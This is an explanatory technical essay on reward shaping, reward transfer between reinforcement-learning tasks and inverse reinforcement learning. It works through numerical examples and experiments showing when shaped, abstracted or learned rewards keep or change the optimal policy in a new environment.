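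A smaller bonus only moves the threshold. Charging is better if the bonus is below about 1.39 when the charger is five steps in, or below about 0.82 when it is ten steps in. However small the bonus, there is a distance at which the loop yields more reward, so a designer who doesn't know how far away the charger will be in the next building cannot choose a safe size.

Now replace the bonus with a potential of 2 for every position in the room and 0 elsewhere, including at the charger. Entering the room gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. One lap is worth

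1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0,

so the robot gains nothing by looping. On the way to the charger, it gets 1.8 for entering, −0.2 for each of the four steps inside the room, and −2 on the step that reaches the charger. With discounting, these also add up to 0, which leaves the 5.90 from the charger itself. Charging is again the better choice, as the policy invariance theorem guarantees.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same only when the task reward of 10 is kept. Suppose the designer concludes from the source task that only being in the room matters, and replaces the whole reward with 2 for every step that ends in the room, including the step that reaches the charger. In the source task, the best policy is still to go in and reach the charger, because the only other choice is to stay outside and get no reward.

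In the target task, a robot that enters and walks to the charger collects a reward of 2 on each of six steps, worth 2 × (1 − 0.9⁶)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.37. A robot that enters and stays in the room without charging collects 2 on every step forever, worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy is therefore to avoid the charger.

Potential-based shaping cannot fix this. Let s₀ be the position just outside the door, and take any bounded potential Φ that is 0 at the charger. The shaping rewards along any path from s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀), whether the path ends at the charger or goes on forever. The value of going to the charger becomes 9.37 − Φ(s₀) and the value of staying becomes 20 − Φ(s₀), so staying is still better by 10.63.

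The designer could break the rule about final states by giving the charger its own potential. This adds 0.9⁶ times that potential to the charging route's return, so any potential above 20 would make charging the best choice. But the potential would then act as a new reward for reaching the charger. Potential-based shaping cannot supply the information that the abstraction removed, so the designer has to put it back.

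### Potentials from an abstract model

Choosing a potential by hand is hard in a large environment. Cipollone and colleagues compute one from an abstract model of the task. The designer supplies a simplified task with its own states, actions and transitions, and a program solves it to find the optimal value V̄\* of each abstract state. Each detailed state s then gets the optimal value of its abstract state as its potential:

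Φ(s) = V̄\*(φ(s)).

In a row of rooms with the goal at one end, entering the goal gives a reward of 1. If abstract moves never fail and the abstract discount factor is 0.9, the room next to the goal has a value of 1, the room before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. If the detailed task has a discount factor of 0.98, walking from the room valued at 0.81 into the room valued at 0.9 gives a shaping reward of 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.072. Each step within the room valued at 0.9 gives 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.018, regardless of direction. The potential therefore guides the agent to the right room but doesn't help it find the next door.

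Cipollone and colleagues deliberately leave the potential in place when an episode ends. Their tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and each training episode stops after a fixed number of steps. If the final potential were zero, every episode that failed to reach the goal from a given start s₀ would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent stopped just short of the goal or wandered in the wrong direction. Keeping the discounted final potential, γⁿΦ(sₙ), in the return gives near misses a higher score.

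Grześ showed that that term can also change which policy is best. Suppose the room next to the goal contains a pit, and falling into it ends the episode. The abstraction treats the pit as part of the room, so the pit has a potential of 1. With γ = 0.98, an agent that falls into the pit on its fifth step gets 0.98⁵ = 0.90 from the final potential. An agent that reaches the goal on its twentieth step gets 0.98¹⁹ = 0.68 from the task reward, and nothing from the final potential because a goal has no further value. The shaped reward therefore favours the pit, although the original task gives no reward for falling into it. Cipollone and colleagues call the shaped task "biased" for this reason.

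Cipollone and colleagues correct the bias by training two learners on the same states, actions and outcomes. The first learns from the shaped reward and chooses all the actions. The second learns only from the task reward, and its policy is the final result. The second learner needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy while another policy chooses the actions. Q-learning can do this if the acting policy keeps trying every action in every state with positive probability. The researchers prove that under this condition the second learner converges to the optimal policy, however bad the abstraction is.

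The proof assumes unlimited experience and does not limit how long learning might take. In the pit example, the acting learner would head for the pit, and the unshaped learner would learn about the goal only from occasional random moves that reached it. A misleading abstraction could therefore delay learning for a very long time. Cipollone and colleagues also tested abstract maps that included impossible moves, and these errors slowed learning but did not prevent it. In their experiment with a neural network and a robot with continuous movement, the published curve shows the biased learner's performance, so it is not evidence that the correction works there.

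### How much a bad abstract model can cost

Since the biased learner chooses where the agent goes, it matters how good its policy is. Cipollone and colleagues measure this by the exploration loss L. It is the largest difference, over all starting states, between the best possible value under the task reward and the value of the policy that is best under the biased reward. They prove that

L ≤ 2|S̄|(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)².

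The symbols have the following meanings:

- |S̄| is the number of abstract states.
- γ is the discount factor of the detailed task.
- ν measures how much states on a border differ in worth. For each pair of neighbouring regions, take all the detailed states in which an agent can arrive when it crosses from one to the other. ν is the smallest number for which the optimal values of these arrival states always lie within ν of some common value for that crossing.
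- ε measures how differently two policies move between regions. One policy is best for the biased reward and the other is best for the task reward. From any starting state, consider the probability that a policy stays in the current region for a given number of steps and then enters a given other region. The two policies' probabilities never differ by more than ε.

The theorem also assumes that the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and that the abstraction keeps goal states separate from all others. A room label that covers both the charger and the floor around it would break the second assumption.

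A region can contain states of very different value without making ν large, provided that the states where the agent enters it have similar values. If a single doorway connects each pair of rooms, then ν = 0, however large the rooms are. A wide border can make ν larger. Suppose γ = 0.95 and an agent can enter a region at points from one to ten moves from the goal. The optimal values at these points range from 1 down to 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so ν is about 0.185. The divided workshop has the same problem if both of its halves open onto one corridor, since the robot may enter either close to the exit or in the dead end.

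As a numerical guarantee, however, the bound is very weak. With eight abstract states, γ = 0.95, ε = 0 and ν = 0.01, it gives

2 × 8 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.01)/(0.05)² = 0.152/0.0025 = 60.8.

The agent can collect the goal reward only once, so no value in these tasks exceeds 1. The loss can't exceed 1 either, so a bound of 60.8 doesn't rule out any possible loss. For the bound to fall to 1, ν would have to be about 0.00016.

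The bound is so large partly because its proof adds up worst cases. The proof first bounds the loss from one poor choice of how to leave a region, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This loss is at most 2|S̄|(ε + γν)/(1 − γ), which is already 3.04 in the example. The proof then allows for a similar mistake in every region the agent visits, which multiplies the limit by another 1/(1 − γ), or 20.

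The other measure, ε, is even harder to keep small. If moves never fail and both policies are deterministic, the probabilities in its definition can only be 0 or 1. A biased policy that takes one step longer to leave a room then has ε = 1, and the bound rises to at least 6,400. A designer also cannot calculate ε in advance without knowing the optimal policy, which the agent is supposed to find. An impossible move in the abstract map affects the bound only through ε, because it can change the biased policy.

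In a task that never ends, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the loss is zero for any abstract model. The bound therefore matters only when episodes can end in a state with nonzero potential. It shows that some features of an abstraction help, such as few regions and narrow borders, but it can't guarantee that a particular abstract model is safe in a new building.

### Rewards on abstract states

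Some methods define the entire training reward on the abstract states, replacing the task reward. *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2020) does this when a good potential is too hard to compute. The designer needs an abstraction and a good abstract policy, which assigns one action to each abstract state. An agent that follows this policy in the detailed task must lose at most a small amount ε_V compared with the best policy.

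The designer then constructs an abstract task in which this policy is the only best one. In every abstract state, its action must have a Q-value at least δ higher than any other action. The margin δ protects against imperfect learning. If the agent's policy falls short of the best value in the shaped task by at most ε_opt, its chance of choosing a wrong action in any state is at most ε_opt/δ. Finally, each detailed state receives the reward of its abstract state:

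R̂(s, a) = R_φ(φ(s), a).

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method in a game on a row of 15 cells. The agent can collect a star worth 1, which ends the game, a plus worth 0.04, and a dot that adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. The full state records the positions of the agent and all three objects, so there are 15⁴, or 50,625, states. Their abstraction keeps only the positions of the agent and the star, which leaves 225. Over 30 runs, agents trained on the shaped environment did better than agents trained on the original reward or with potential-based shaping. The potential came from an imperfect policy, so the result doesn't show that a good potential would have done worse.

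Whether this abstraction is suitable depends on the game's time limit as well as its objects and their rewards. The plus reappears in the same cell after each collection, so the agent can step away and back to collect it again. A game lasts at most 30 steps and the plus starts four cells away, so the agent can collect it at most 14 times, for a total of 0.56. Without the time limit, and with the game's discount factor of 0.99, collecting the plus every second step forever would be worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2, which is more than the star is worth. An abstraction that ignores the plus would then leave out the most rewarding behaviour.

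Kamalaruban and colleagues prove separate guarantees for designers who can change the environment's dynamics and for those who can change only the reward. Someone who transfers a reward to a new building is usually in the latter position. The loss in the original task is then at most

ε_V + R_max/((1 − γ)δ) × [2γβR_φ/(1 − γ)² + ε_opt].

Here R_max is the largest task reward and R_φ is the largest absolute value of any abstract reward. β measures how much the real dynamics differ from a simplified version in which an agent that moves into a region is equally likely to land anywhere in it. For each state and action, the gap between the two is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simplified probabilities of all possible next states. β is the largest such gap, and it cannot exceed 2.

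Real movement is rarely spread evenly like this. In a room of 25 cells, a robot whose moves never fail lands in one cell with certainty, but the simplified dynamics give each cell a probability of at most 1/25. The differences between these probabilities add up to at least 1.92. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, and R_max and R_φ both 1, the term containing β is then about 292,000, although no policy in such a task can be worth more than 20. For that term to fall to 20, β would have to be about 0.00013.

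Devidze gives a similar result for a method that averages rewards and transitions within each group of merged states, designs a reward for the averaged task and copies it back to the detailed states. Any policy optimal for the copied reward is close to optimal for the original task if, for any given action, states in the same group give similar immediate rewards and have similar chances of leading to each group. The possible loss grows with the differences between states in the same group, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)² for rewards and 1/(1 − γ)³ for transitions. At γ = 0.95, those factors are 400 and 8,000.

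The other condition is again that the real dynamics are close to an even spread within each group. The total difference between the two may be at most (1 − γ)²g/(2γR_max), where g is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one in the averaged task. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 10 and g = 1, this limit is about 0.00013. Merging even two cells exceeds it if a move always lands in the same one, because the difference is then at least 1.

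Devidze's own test with the key and the goal does not meet the condition, because an agent that tries to pick up the key usually stays where it is instead of landing at random within its stretch of the line, which the abstraction divides into lengths of 0.05. The designed reward still helped the agent learn a task it failed to learn from the original reward. The conditions are therefore sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary.

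A transferred reward may fail these conditions in its new task, because they all depend on the particular combination of abstraction and dynamics. In the charger's source task, the abstract policy "walk forward into the room" is optimal, so ε_V = 0. In a target room where the charger stands round a corner, no policy that assigns one direction to the whole room can reach it reliably, and ε_V may be as large as the value of charging. The designer would have to check the conditions again for each new building, which requires knowing how the agent moves there and roughly what it ought to do. If the check is wrong, the learner in Cipollone and colleagues' method can eventually correct the mistake because it trains on the task reward, but an agent trained only on abstract rewards will keep doing whatever those rewards favour.

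## What happened when shaping rewards were carried to new tasks?

An agent that still receives the correct task reward can in principle recover from bad shaping, but the theory sets no limit on how long that takes. Several experiments have measured the delay. In the most direct experiments, Konidaris and colleagues had agents learn a shaping reward in small tasks and use it in a larger one.

### Agent-space and reward-linked tasks

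Konidaris and colleagues give the agent two descriptions of its situation. The problem-space is the state description for one task, such as the robot's position on the map of one building, and it has to include everything the agent needs to solve that task. The agent-space consists of the sensor readings that keep their meaning from task to task, like temperature in the earlier two-building example. Formally, a sensor is a function ξ(θ, s), where θ describes the task (for example, the layout of the building) and s is the agent's state in it. "Distance to the nearest wall" is a sensor because the same calculation works for any layout and any position.

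Tasks are related if they share an agent-space. They are reward-linked if the reward also comes from the same sensor in all of them, so that, for example, finding food always earns the same amount. The robot's searches in the two buildings are reward-linked. If the robot had to avoid the warm object in the second building, the tasks would still be related, but the values it learned in the first would not help it in the second.

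The agent first learns a task in its problem-space, which gives it an estimated value v for each state it visited. It then fits a function L(d) that predicts a state's value from the sensor readings d alone. In a new task, L provides the potential of each state, so it acts as a portable shaping function. If a strong signal went with high values in earlier tasks, the agent now receives a reward for approaching that signal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent can also use L to set its initial value estimates.

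The agent still learns its policy in problem-space, because two places with identical readings may call for different actions. Konidaris and colleagues mention a 1995 job-shop scheduling system that used only shared features. Aliasing, where different states have the same features, occasionally led it into loops, and its designers had to add a loop detector.

### Following a beacon

In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) first tried the idea on a puzzle in which an agent moves a rod around obstacles until its tip touches a target. The 2012 version used the same design. The agent can slide the rod one unit forwards or backwards along its length, or turn it by 10 degrees. Each action gives a reward of −1, and touching the target gives a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode.

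The workspace also contains five beacons, whose signals weaken with distance. A sensor at the tip of the rod measures each signal separately. These readings form the agent-space, and L is a linear or quadratic function of them.

Each agent trained on small workspaces, 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 units, drawn from a random set of 100. After each workspace, the experimenters cleared the agent's table of values but kept L. They then tested the agent on a 40 × 40 workspace with L fixed. This workspace has up to 57,600 combinations of position and angle, and its shortest solution takes 69 steps.

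In the first experiment, one beacon always stood on the target and the other four stood at random places. Agents without transfer took over 100,000 steps on average to reach the target for the first time. The average fell to just over 70,000 at most after one training task, and to between 20,000 and 40,000 after six. In a second experiment, the target had one beacon to its left, one above it and one to its right. This arrangement is harder for L to represent but carries more information, and a single training task reduced the steps needed to first reach the target to just over 25,000 at most.

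Transfer helped most in the first few episodes. Agents with transfer took about as many episodes to settle on a final route as agents whose values all started at an optimistic 500, and slightly more than agents whose values started at 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that the agents had to "unlearn" some overly optimistic estimates after finding the target.

### When the beacon misleads

Konidaris and colleagues then tested how much error the method could tolerate. They used a single beacon and placed it at

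b = (1 − η)g + ηr,

where g is the target's position, r is a random position and η is the noise level. At η = 0 the beacon stands on the target, at 0.5 it stands halfway between the target and a random point, and at 1 its position has nothing to do with the target.

In one test, the training tasks and the test task had the same noise level, η. Transfer shortened the search for the first solution when η was 0.6 or lower. At higher noise levels, agents trained on more tasks generally did worse, up to somewhere between five and ten tasks. Training on more tasks than that made little further difference.

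In the other test, the beacon stood exactly on the target throughout training, and noise appeared only in the test task. This is closer to a designer reusing a reward that worked well before. Transfer helped while η was below 0.5. When the beacon was fully random, an agent with transfer could take nearly four times as long to find its first solution as an agent without it, and more training made the delay worse.

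Noise that appears only in the target task probably does more harm because the agent has learned to rely on the beacon. After training with perfect beacons, the agent starts the test with high values for all the states around the beacon, and it has to visit those states and lower their values before it prefers other parts of the workspace. An agent that trains with unreliable beacons finds only a weak link between signal and value, so L gives it little guidance, good or bad.

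In both tests, as long as η was below 1, agents soon did better after the first episode than agents learning from scratch, even if they had been slower to find the target at first. Once an agent has touched the target, it can learn from the real reward of 1,000, and its estimates along the route begin to reflect that reward. Konidaris and Barto point out that L sets only the starting value of a state the agent has not yet visited. It never overwrites a value learned from experience. Konidaris and colleagues report no such advantage at η = 1, where the beacon carries no information about the target.

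The tests changed how well a sensor reading predicted success, but success still meant touching the target and earned the same reward. All these tasks were therefore reward-linked, even when the beacon was random.

### Can an agent tell whether two tasks match?

Konidaris and colleagues argue that an agent cannot tell from its experience of the source task whether its old values will apply in a new one. Knowing in advance would prevent most of this trouble, but the agent needs at least one full episode in the new task to find out whether the two are reward-linked. Suppose a robot has learned to look for heat because the warm object was always the one it had to fetch. In the next building the warm object is a fire, and reaching it gives a reward of −10 instead of +10. The robot's sensors and movements work exactly as before, and every step up to the last gives the same reward in both buildings,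 so the robot cannot tell the difference until the end.

The argument assumes the agent knows nothing else about the new task, an assumption Konidaris and colleagues consider unrealistic. If the designer can supply the new reward function as a formula, a program can apply it to situations from the source task and compare the results with the rewards the agent received there. A written label or description of each task might also help, if the agent has seen enough tasks to learn which descriptions go with which rewards.

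Later theory also requires the rewards to match. Vereecken and colleagues write each task's reward as a weighted sum of outcomes. Their theorem on optimal transfer requires, among other conditions, that the source and target tasks give those outcomes the same weights. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers changes in reward but not yet changes in dynamics. Its method uses Q-values from several source behaviours to calculate bounds on the Q-values for the new reward, and rules out some actions before learning starts. The method provably keeps the optimal policy if the initial bounds are correct.

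### Robot football, heavier poles and new enemies

Konidaris and colleagues also tested transfer in Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which "keepers" try to keep the ball from "takers". They trained keepers in a three-against-two game and moved them to larger games. The agent-space was the full list of distances and angles for five against four. In smaller games, the program treated the missing players as present but too badly placed to matter.

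The table shows the average time, in simulated hours, that keepers needed to reach a fixed standard of play over 20 runs.

| Training episodes at 3 v 2 | Time spent at 3 v 2 | Further time needed at 4 v 3 | Further time needed at 5 v 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 14.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

Long training in the small game saved a lot of time in the larger ones, but whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the time spent in the small game counts. When it is included, no amount of earlier practice reduced the total time for four against three. For five against four, 1,000 practice episodes reduced the total from 7.5 hours to 5.8, but 5,000 raised it to 18.7.

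An agent can also transfer a policy instead of a value predictor. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) start with a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action its old policy would have chosen. A second value function, learned alongside the main one, turns this reward into a potential that changes during training. Brys and colleagues say the method therefore keeps the convergence guarantees of potential-based shaping.

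The experiments used three pairs of tasks, with 100 trials each. In the first, an agent that had learned to balance a pole on a cart then had to balance a pole ten times as heavy, so only the dynamics changed. In the second, the agent moved from a two-dimensional version of Mountain Car to a three-dimensional one. In the third, it learned a level of a Mario game without enemies and then played the same level with enemies.

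Shaping improved learning in every case, even when the source policy was still poor after only 10 or 25 episodes of practice. Brys and colleagues compared it with a method that follows the source policy directly, all the time at first and then less and less often. A good source policy gave that method a much better start, but with a poor one in Mountain Car, it did worse than learning from scratch. Shaping was probably less sensitive to a poor source policy because the agent weighs that policy's preferred actions against the rewards it gets in the new task.

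### False passages in an abstract map

The agents in these experiments learned their shaping rewards from earlier tasks. Other researchers have instead given an agent a map with deliberate errors, which makes the effect of each kind of error easier to see.

Cipollone and colleagues used a grid of eight rooms in which 4% of moves went astray and each episode lasted at most 70 steps. They compared an abstract map with one state per room to two faulty versions of it. The first added a false passage from one region straight to the goal. The second also added a false passage into that region from a room the agent had no reason to visit.

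Cipollone and colleagues trained each agent ten times for 400,000 steps. Learning was slower with one false passage and slower still with two, but the agents reached the desired policy with all three maps. The researchers report these results only as curves, without figures for the delay. In a separate comparison on the same grid, an agent without shaping had not settled on a good policy after 300,000 steps. They conclude that even a badly wrong map was more useful than none.

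The curves show the performance of the second learner, which receives no shaping. The test therefore shows that the two learners together can tolerate false passages, but not how well the shaped learner would have done alone.

### Coarse and fine maps

Before their work on maps built from exploration, Burden and Kudenko examined how detailed a map should be in *Using Uniform State Abstractions For Reward Shaping With Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agent collected flags in a maze and carried them to a goal, earning 100 for picking up each flag and another 1,000 for delivering it. To make the maps, they divided the maze into square tiles, from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 cells, ignoring its walls. They compared agents that used these maps with one that used a hand-made map of the rooms and one that had no shaping, running each agent ten times in each of six mazes.

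In the basic maze, agents using tiles of any size learned faster than the agent without shaping, and some using small tiles did better than the agent using the hand-made rooms. The potential changes only when the agent crosses from one tile to another. An agent walking in a straight line crosses a border every three steps with the smallest tiles and every ten with the largest, so small tiles guide it more often. Small tiles also take much longer to compute. The agent using the 5 × 5 map learned about as well as the one using the hand-made map, and the two took a comparable time to run.

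Many of the tiles had a wall running through them. In *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Burden (2020) explains how such a wall can mislead the agent. Suppose an agent goes from tile A into tile B to fetch a flag, and the map shows the next step as B to C. A wall cuts B in two, so the agent has to return to A and go round. The shaping reward penalises that return because it is a step backwards on the map, so the agent avoids the correct route at first. Over many episodes, the larger reward at the goal raises the agent's estimate of the value of going back through A, until the agent takes that route despite the penalty. In Burden's experiments, any such delay was shorter than the time that shaping saved.

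The agents failed in one maze, a copy of the basic maze with every cell enlarged to a 3 × 3 block. They settled into a policy that left one flag behind. This also happened with the hand-made map. Burden suggests that reaching the right abstract state helped little because the states were so large compared with a single step.

Burden acknowledges that the comparison with no shaping is not quite fair. Every map included the tile or room where each flag lay and which tiles or rooms connected, while the unshaped agent had to discover all of this. Comparing the tiles with the hand-made rooms is fairer because both contained the same kind of knowledge. That comparison suggests that the exact borders of an abstraction matter less than one might expect when the agent still receives the task reward, which can correct errors the borders cause.

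### Revising wrong advice

If a map is wrong, an agent can also correct the map itself while it learns. Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, start with a designer's abstract model and update it after every episode. If the agent moved from abstract state z to z′ during the episode, the program changes the probability P of that transition by

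P ← P + α(1 − P).

If the agent did not make the move, the update is

P ← P + α(0 − P).

The program adds any missing move to the model with a probability of 1. It then solves the model again and uses the new values as the potential in the next episode. If α is 0.1, the probability of a false passage falls from 1 to 0.35 over ten episodes. The probability of a real passage falls in the same way if the agent does not use it, so a low probability does not mean that a passage is missing.

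Efthymiadis and Kudenko first tested the method in a flag-collecting maze, with 30 runs of 50,000 episodes. They gave the agents three kinds of wrong advice. The first model contained all the real flags plus two to six that did not exist. The second left out one to three real flags. The third combined both errors with misplaced flags and wrong connections between rooms, and in some runs nothing in it was correct.

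Imaginary flags did no measurable harm, but missing flags and mixed errors slowed learning. Revision helped most with the mixed errors, after which the agent performed almost as well as one with a correct model. Efthymiadis and Kudenko's explanation for the first result is that an agent never receives a shaping reward for a move it cannot make, and the rest of the model still guides it to the goal. Their conclusion that extra false information needs no revision seems too general, because false passages slowed learning in Cipollone and colleagues' test. As in the divided workshop, an agent can still collect a shaping reward for entering a dead end.

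In the second, riskier test, a small drone had to find a villain in one of four buildings. It earned a reward of 1,000 for success and lost 50 if the enemy caught it, which ended the episode. Each building had a fairly safe route, but elsewhere the chance of capture was 40–60% in rooms and 70–90% in corridors. The advice contained two to five errors. For example, it might omit a room, add a nonexistent corridor and list every corridor as safe.

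With revision, the drone soon performed about as well as one with correct advice. Without revision, it took around 1,000 episodes to find the best policy in most buildings, and in one it needed more than 4,000 before it began to improve. A drone with no advice had not found a good policy within the roughly 3,000 episodes covered by the published curves. After 15,000 episodes, all the agents performed equally well. In a simulator, the bad advice led to extra training, but a real drone would have been captured in some of those episodes.

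### When nothing corrects the transferred knowledge

In all these shaping experiments, the target task kept its own correct reward, so a wrong first guess at the values of states mostly just slowed learning.

This is less certain when the learning algorithm is more complicated or the agent's state description is incomplete. In *RECREG* (2026), which tests methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a suboptimal policy. Another algorithm, which balances reward against a penalty for unsafe behaviour, ended up with the safest possible policy and earned no reward. These potentials were built for the task at hand, so transfer did not cause the failures. In the Mario experiment, shaping with a well-trained policy led to better final play than learning from scratch. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the agent's incomplete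 view of the game. The final policy could therefore depend on the shaping, and a worse source policy might have made final play worse.

Transferred knowledge can do lasting harm when it determines the actions and nothing in the new task corrects it. Konidaris and colleagues describe X-STAGE, a search method from 2000 in which value estimates from old problems vote on each move in a new one. It starts well but ends with worse solutions than a method that learns each new problem from scratch.

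*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) found a much larger loss in robots. The researchers trained an "editor" that adjusts the actions of an existing robot policy. One version, trained on two tasks, raised success on those tasks from 18% to 87% but reduced it from 23% to 5.4% on 18 other tasks. Training on 16 and then 112 tasks made the editors less harmful and more helpful. An editor is not a shaping reward, because it changes actions directly, but its success on the training tasks did not predict its failure on others.

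None of the shaping experiments replaced the reward in the target task. If Konidaris and colleagues had instead rewarded the agent for touching the beacon, this would have been the same as rewarding it for touching the target during training. But in a test task with a randomly placed beacon, the agent would have learned to steer the rod to the wrong place, and it would have got better at doing so with every further episode.

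## Does a reward learned from behaviour keep its meaning in a new environment?

The shaping experiments relied on a correct task reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, choosing one under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal.

Copying the expert's policy would be simpler than learning a reward, but a policy covers only the environment it came from. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) repeats an example by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can predict where the journey will end but not the turns along the way. If a road closes, someone who knows the destination can find another route, which a list of the usual turns would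 not provide. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. That depends on whether the program finds the reward the expert was pursuing or a different one that fits the same behaviour.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

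A reward of 0 for every step makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Most methods exclude such answers by assuming that the expert chooses somewhat at random but favours better actions. In the maximum-entropy model, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In its simplest form, this gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where Q counts future bonuses as well as rewards. If the expert turns left nine times as often as right, the Q-value of left must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. But a Q-value adds the immediate reward to everything that follows, and the demonstrations do not show how much of the 2.2 comes from each.

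*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an extreme case. The reward r(s, a) = ln π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the expert takes each action, always fits. An expert who turns left 90% of the time would be getting −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. Under this reward every state has a value of zero, because

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(ln π(a|s) + γ × 0) = ln Σₐ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0.

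All next states are therefore equally good, and the agent chooses each action exactly as often as the expert did. This reward only restates the expert's old policy. Because the calculation does not involve the dynamics, the agent would still turn left 90% of the time in a new building, even if left now led down a flight of stairs.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem while developing a practical IRL method. Adversarial IRL alternates between training a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's and training the agent's policy, which earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. In the simplest version, training ends with a reward equal to ln π for the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues found several cases where this reward only made the agent mimic the expert, and the agent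 behaved badly once the environment changed.

### Outcomes with the same average

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so the action has the same Q-value under each, and the two rewards can't be distinguished from any number of demonstrations. In a new environment where the action always leads to B, it is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. If an alternative action gives 0.5 under both, the first reward favours the original action and the second favours the alternative.

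Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves its average over next states (S′) for each state and action in the original environment. They prove that a maximum-entropy expert's policy determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping. They also prove that S′-redistribution can give the learned reward any average value in the new environment, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

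The proof comes down to solving two equations. Let x be the reward for reaching A and y the reward for reaching B. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in the source environment but 0.51 and 0.49 in the target. To fit the behaviour, the average in the source must stay at 1. To make the average in the target −10, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = −10,

which gives x = −549 and y = 551. As long as the two sets of probabilities differ at all, such equations have a solution. The rewards have to be extreme here because the dynamics have barely changed. If no reward could be larger than 10 in size, the average in the target would have to lie between 0.82 and 1.18.

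*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this to whole policies. Even if the dynamics differ only slightly, or only in one state, some rewards that fit the behaviour disagree about the new environment as much as two rewards can. The paper's example is a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source environment, the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. In the target environment, every move succeeds.

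For example, one reward could give 1 for any movement to the right, including diagonals, −1 for any movement to the left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another could give −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first, and the averages for the other directions also match. On the dry floor the diagonals never occur, so the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

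A new discount factor can cause a similar reversal. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. At γ = 0.9, giving s₁ a potential of 100 adds 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracts 100 from the second. After discounting, these changes cancel out, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If someone reuses the reward at γ = 0.95, they lower the detour's return by 5, because 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. A larger potential would distort the choice more, and the demonstrations don't limit its size.

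These are worst-case results for finite environments and unlimited data. They apply to any method that learns only from what can be calculated from Q-values, including the behaviour of optimal experts and of the usual noisy ones. They do not measure how often a learning program will pick a bad reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that a preference for simple rewards could help if the true reward is likely to be simple, and in the grid example the first reward is the simpler one.

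Other kinds of data can also determine the reward. For example, a person can compare a short clip ending in A with one ending in B and say which outcome they prefer. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step possible in the source environment, provided the person's errors follow a particular pattern. The comparisons give no information about steps that are possible only in the target environment.

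The redistribution result also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, but Fu and colleagues had already found a different problem with such rewards.

### A potential tied to the old dynamics

A potential-based reward is harmless under any dynamics if the program calculates it from the state the agent actually reaches. A learned reward that depends only on state and action cannot do this. It can only contain the average potential of the next state, and that average comes from the source environment:

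r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

In the original environment, this reward leads to the same behaviour as r. When the dynamics change, the average inside r̂ still reflects the original dynamics, so the terms no longer cancel.

A robot stands at a junction with two doors. The right-hand door leads to a room with a parcel, and the left-hand door leads to an empty room. Picking up the parcel gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the empty room, the episode ends with no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose IRL recovers a reward that includes a potential of 10 for the parcel room. Turning right then gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, and picking up the parcel gives 1 − 10 = −9. In the target building, the two rooms are swapped.

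| Route | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Source: left to the empty room | 0 | 0 |
| Source: right to the parcel | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target: left to the parcel | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| Target: right to the empty room | 0 | 9 |

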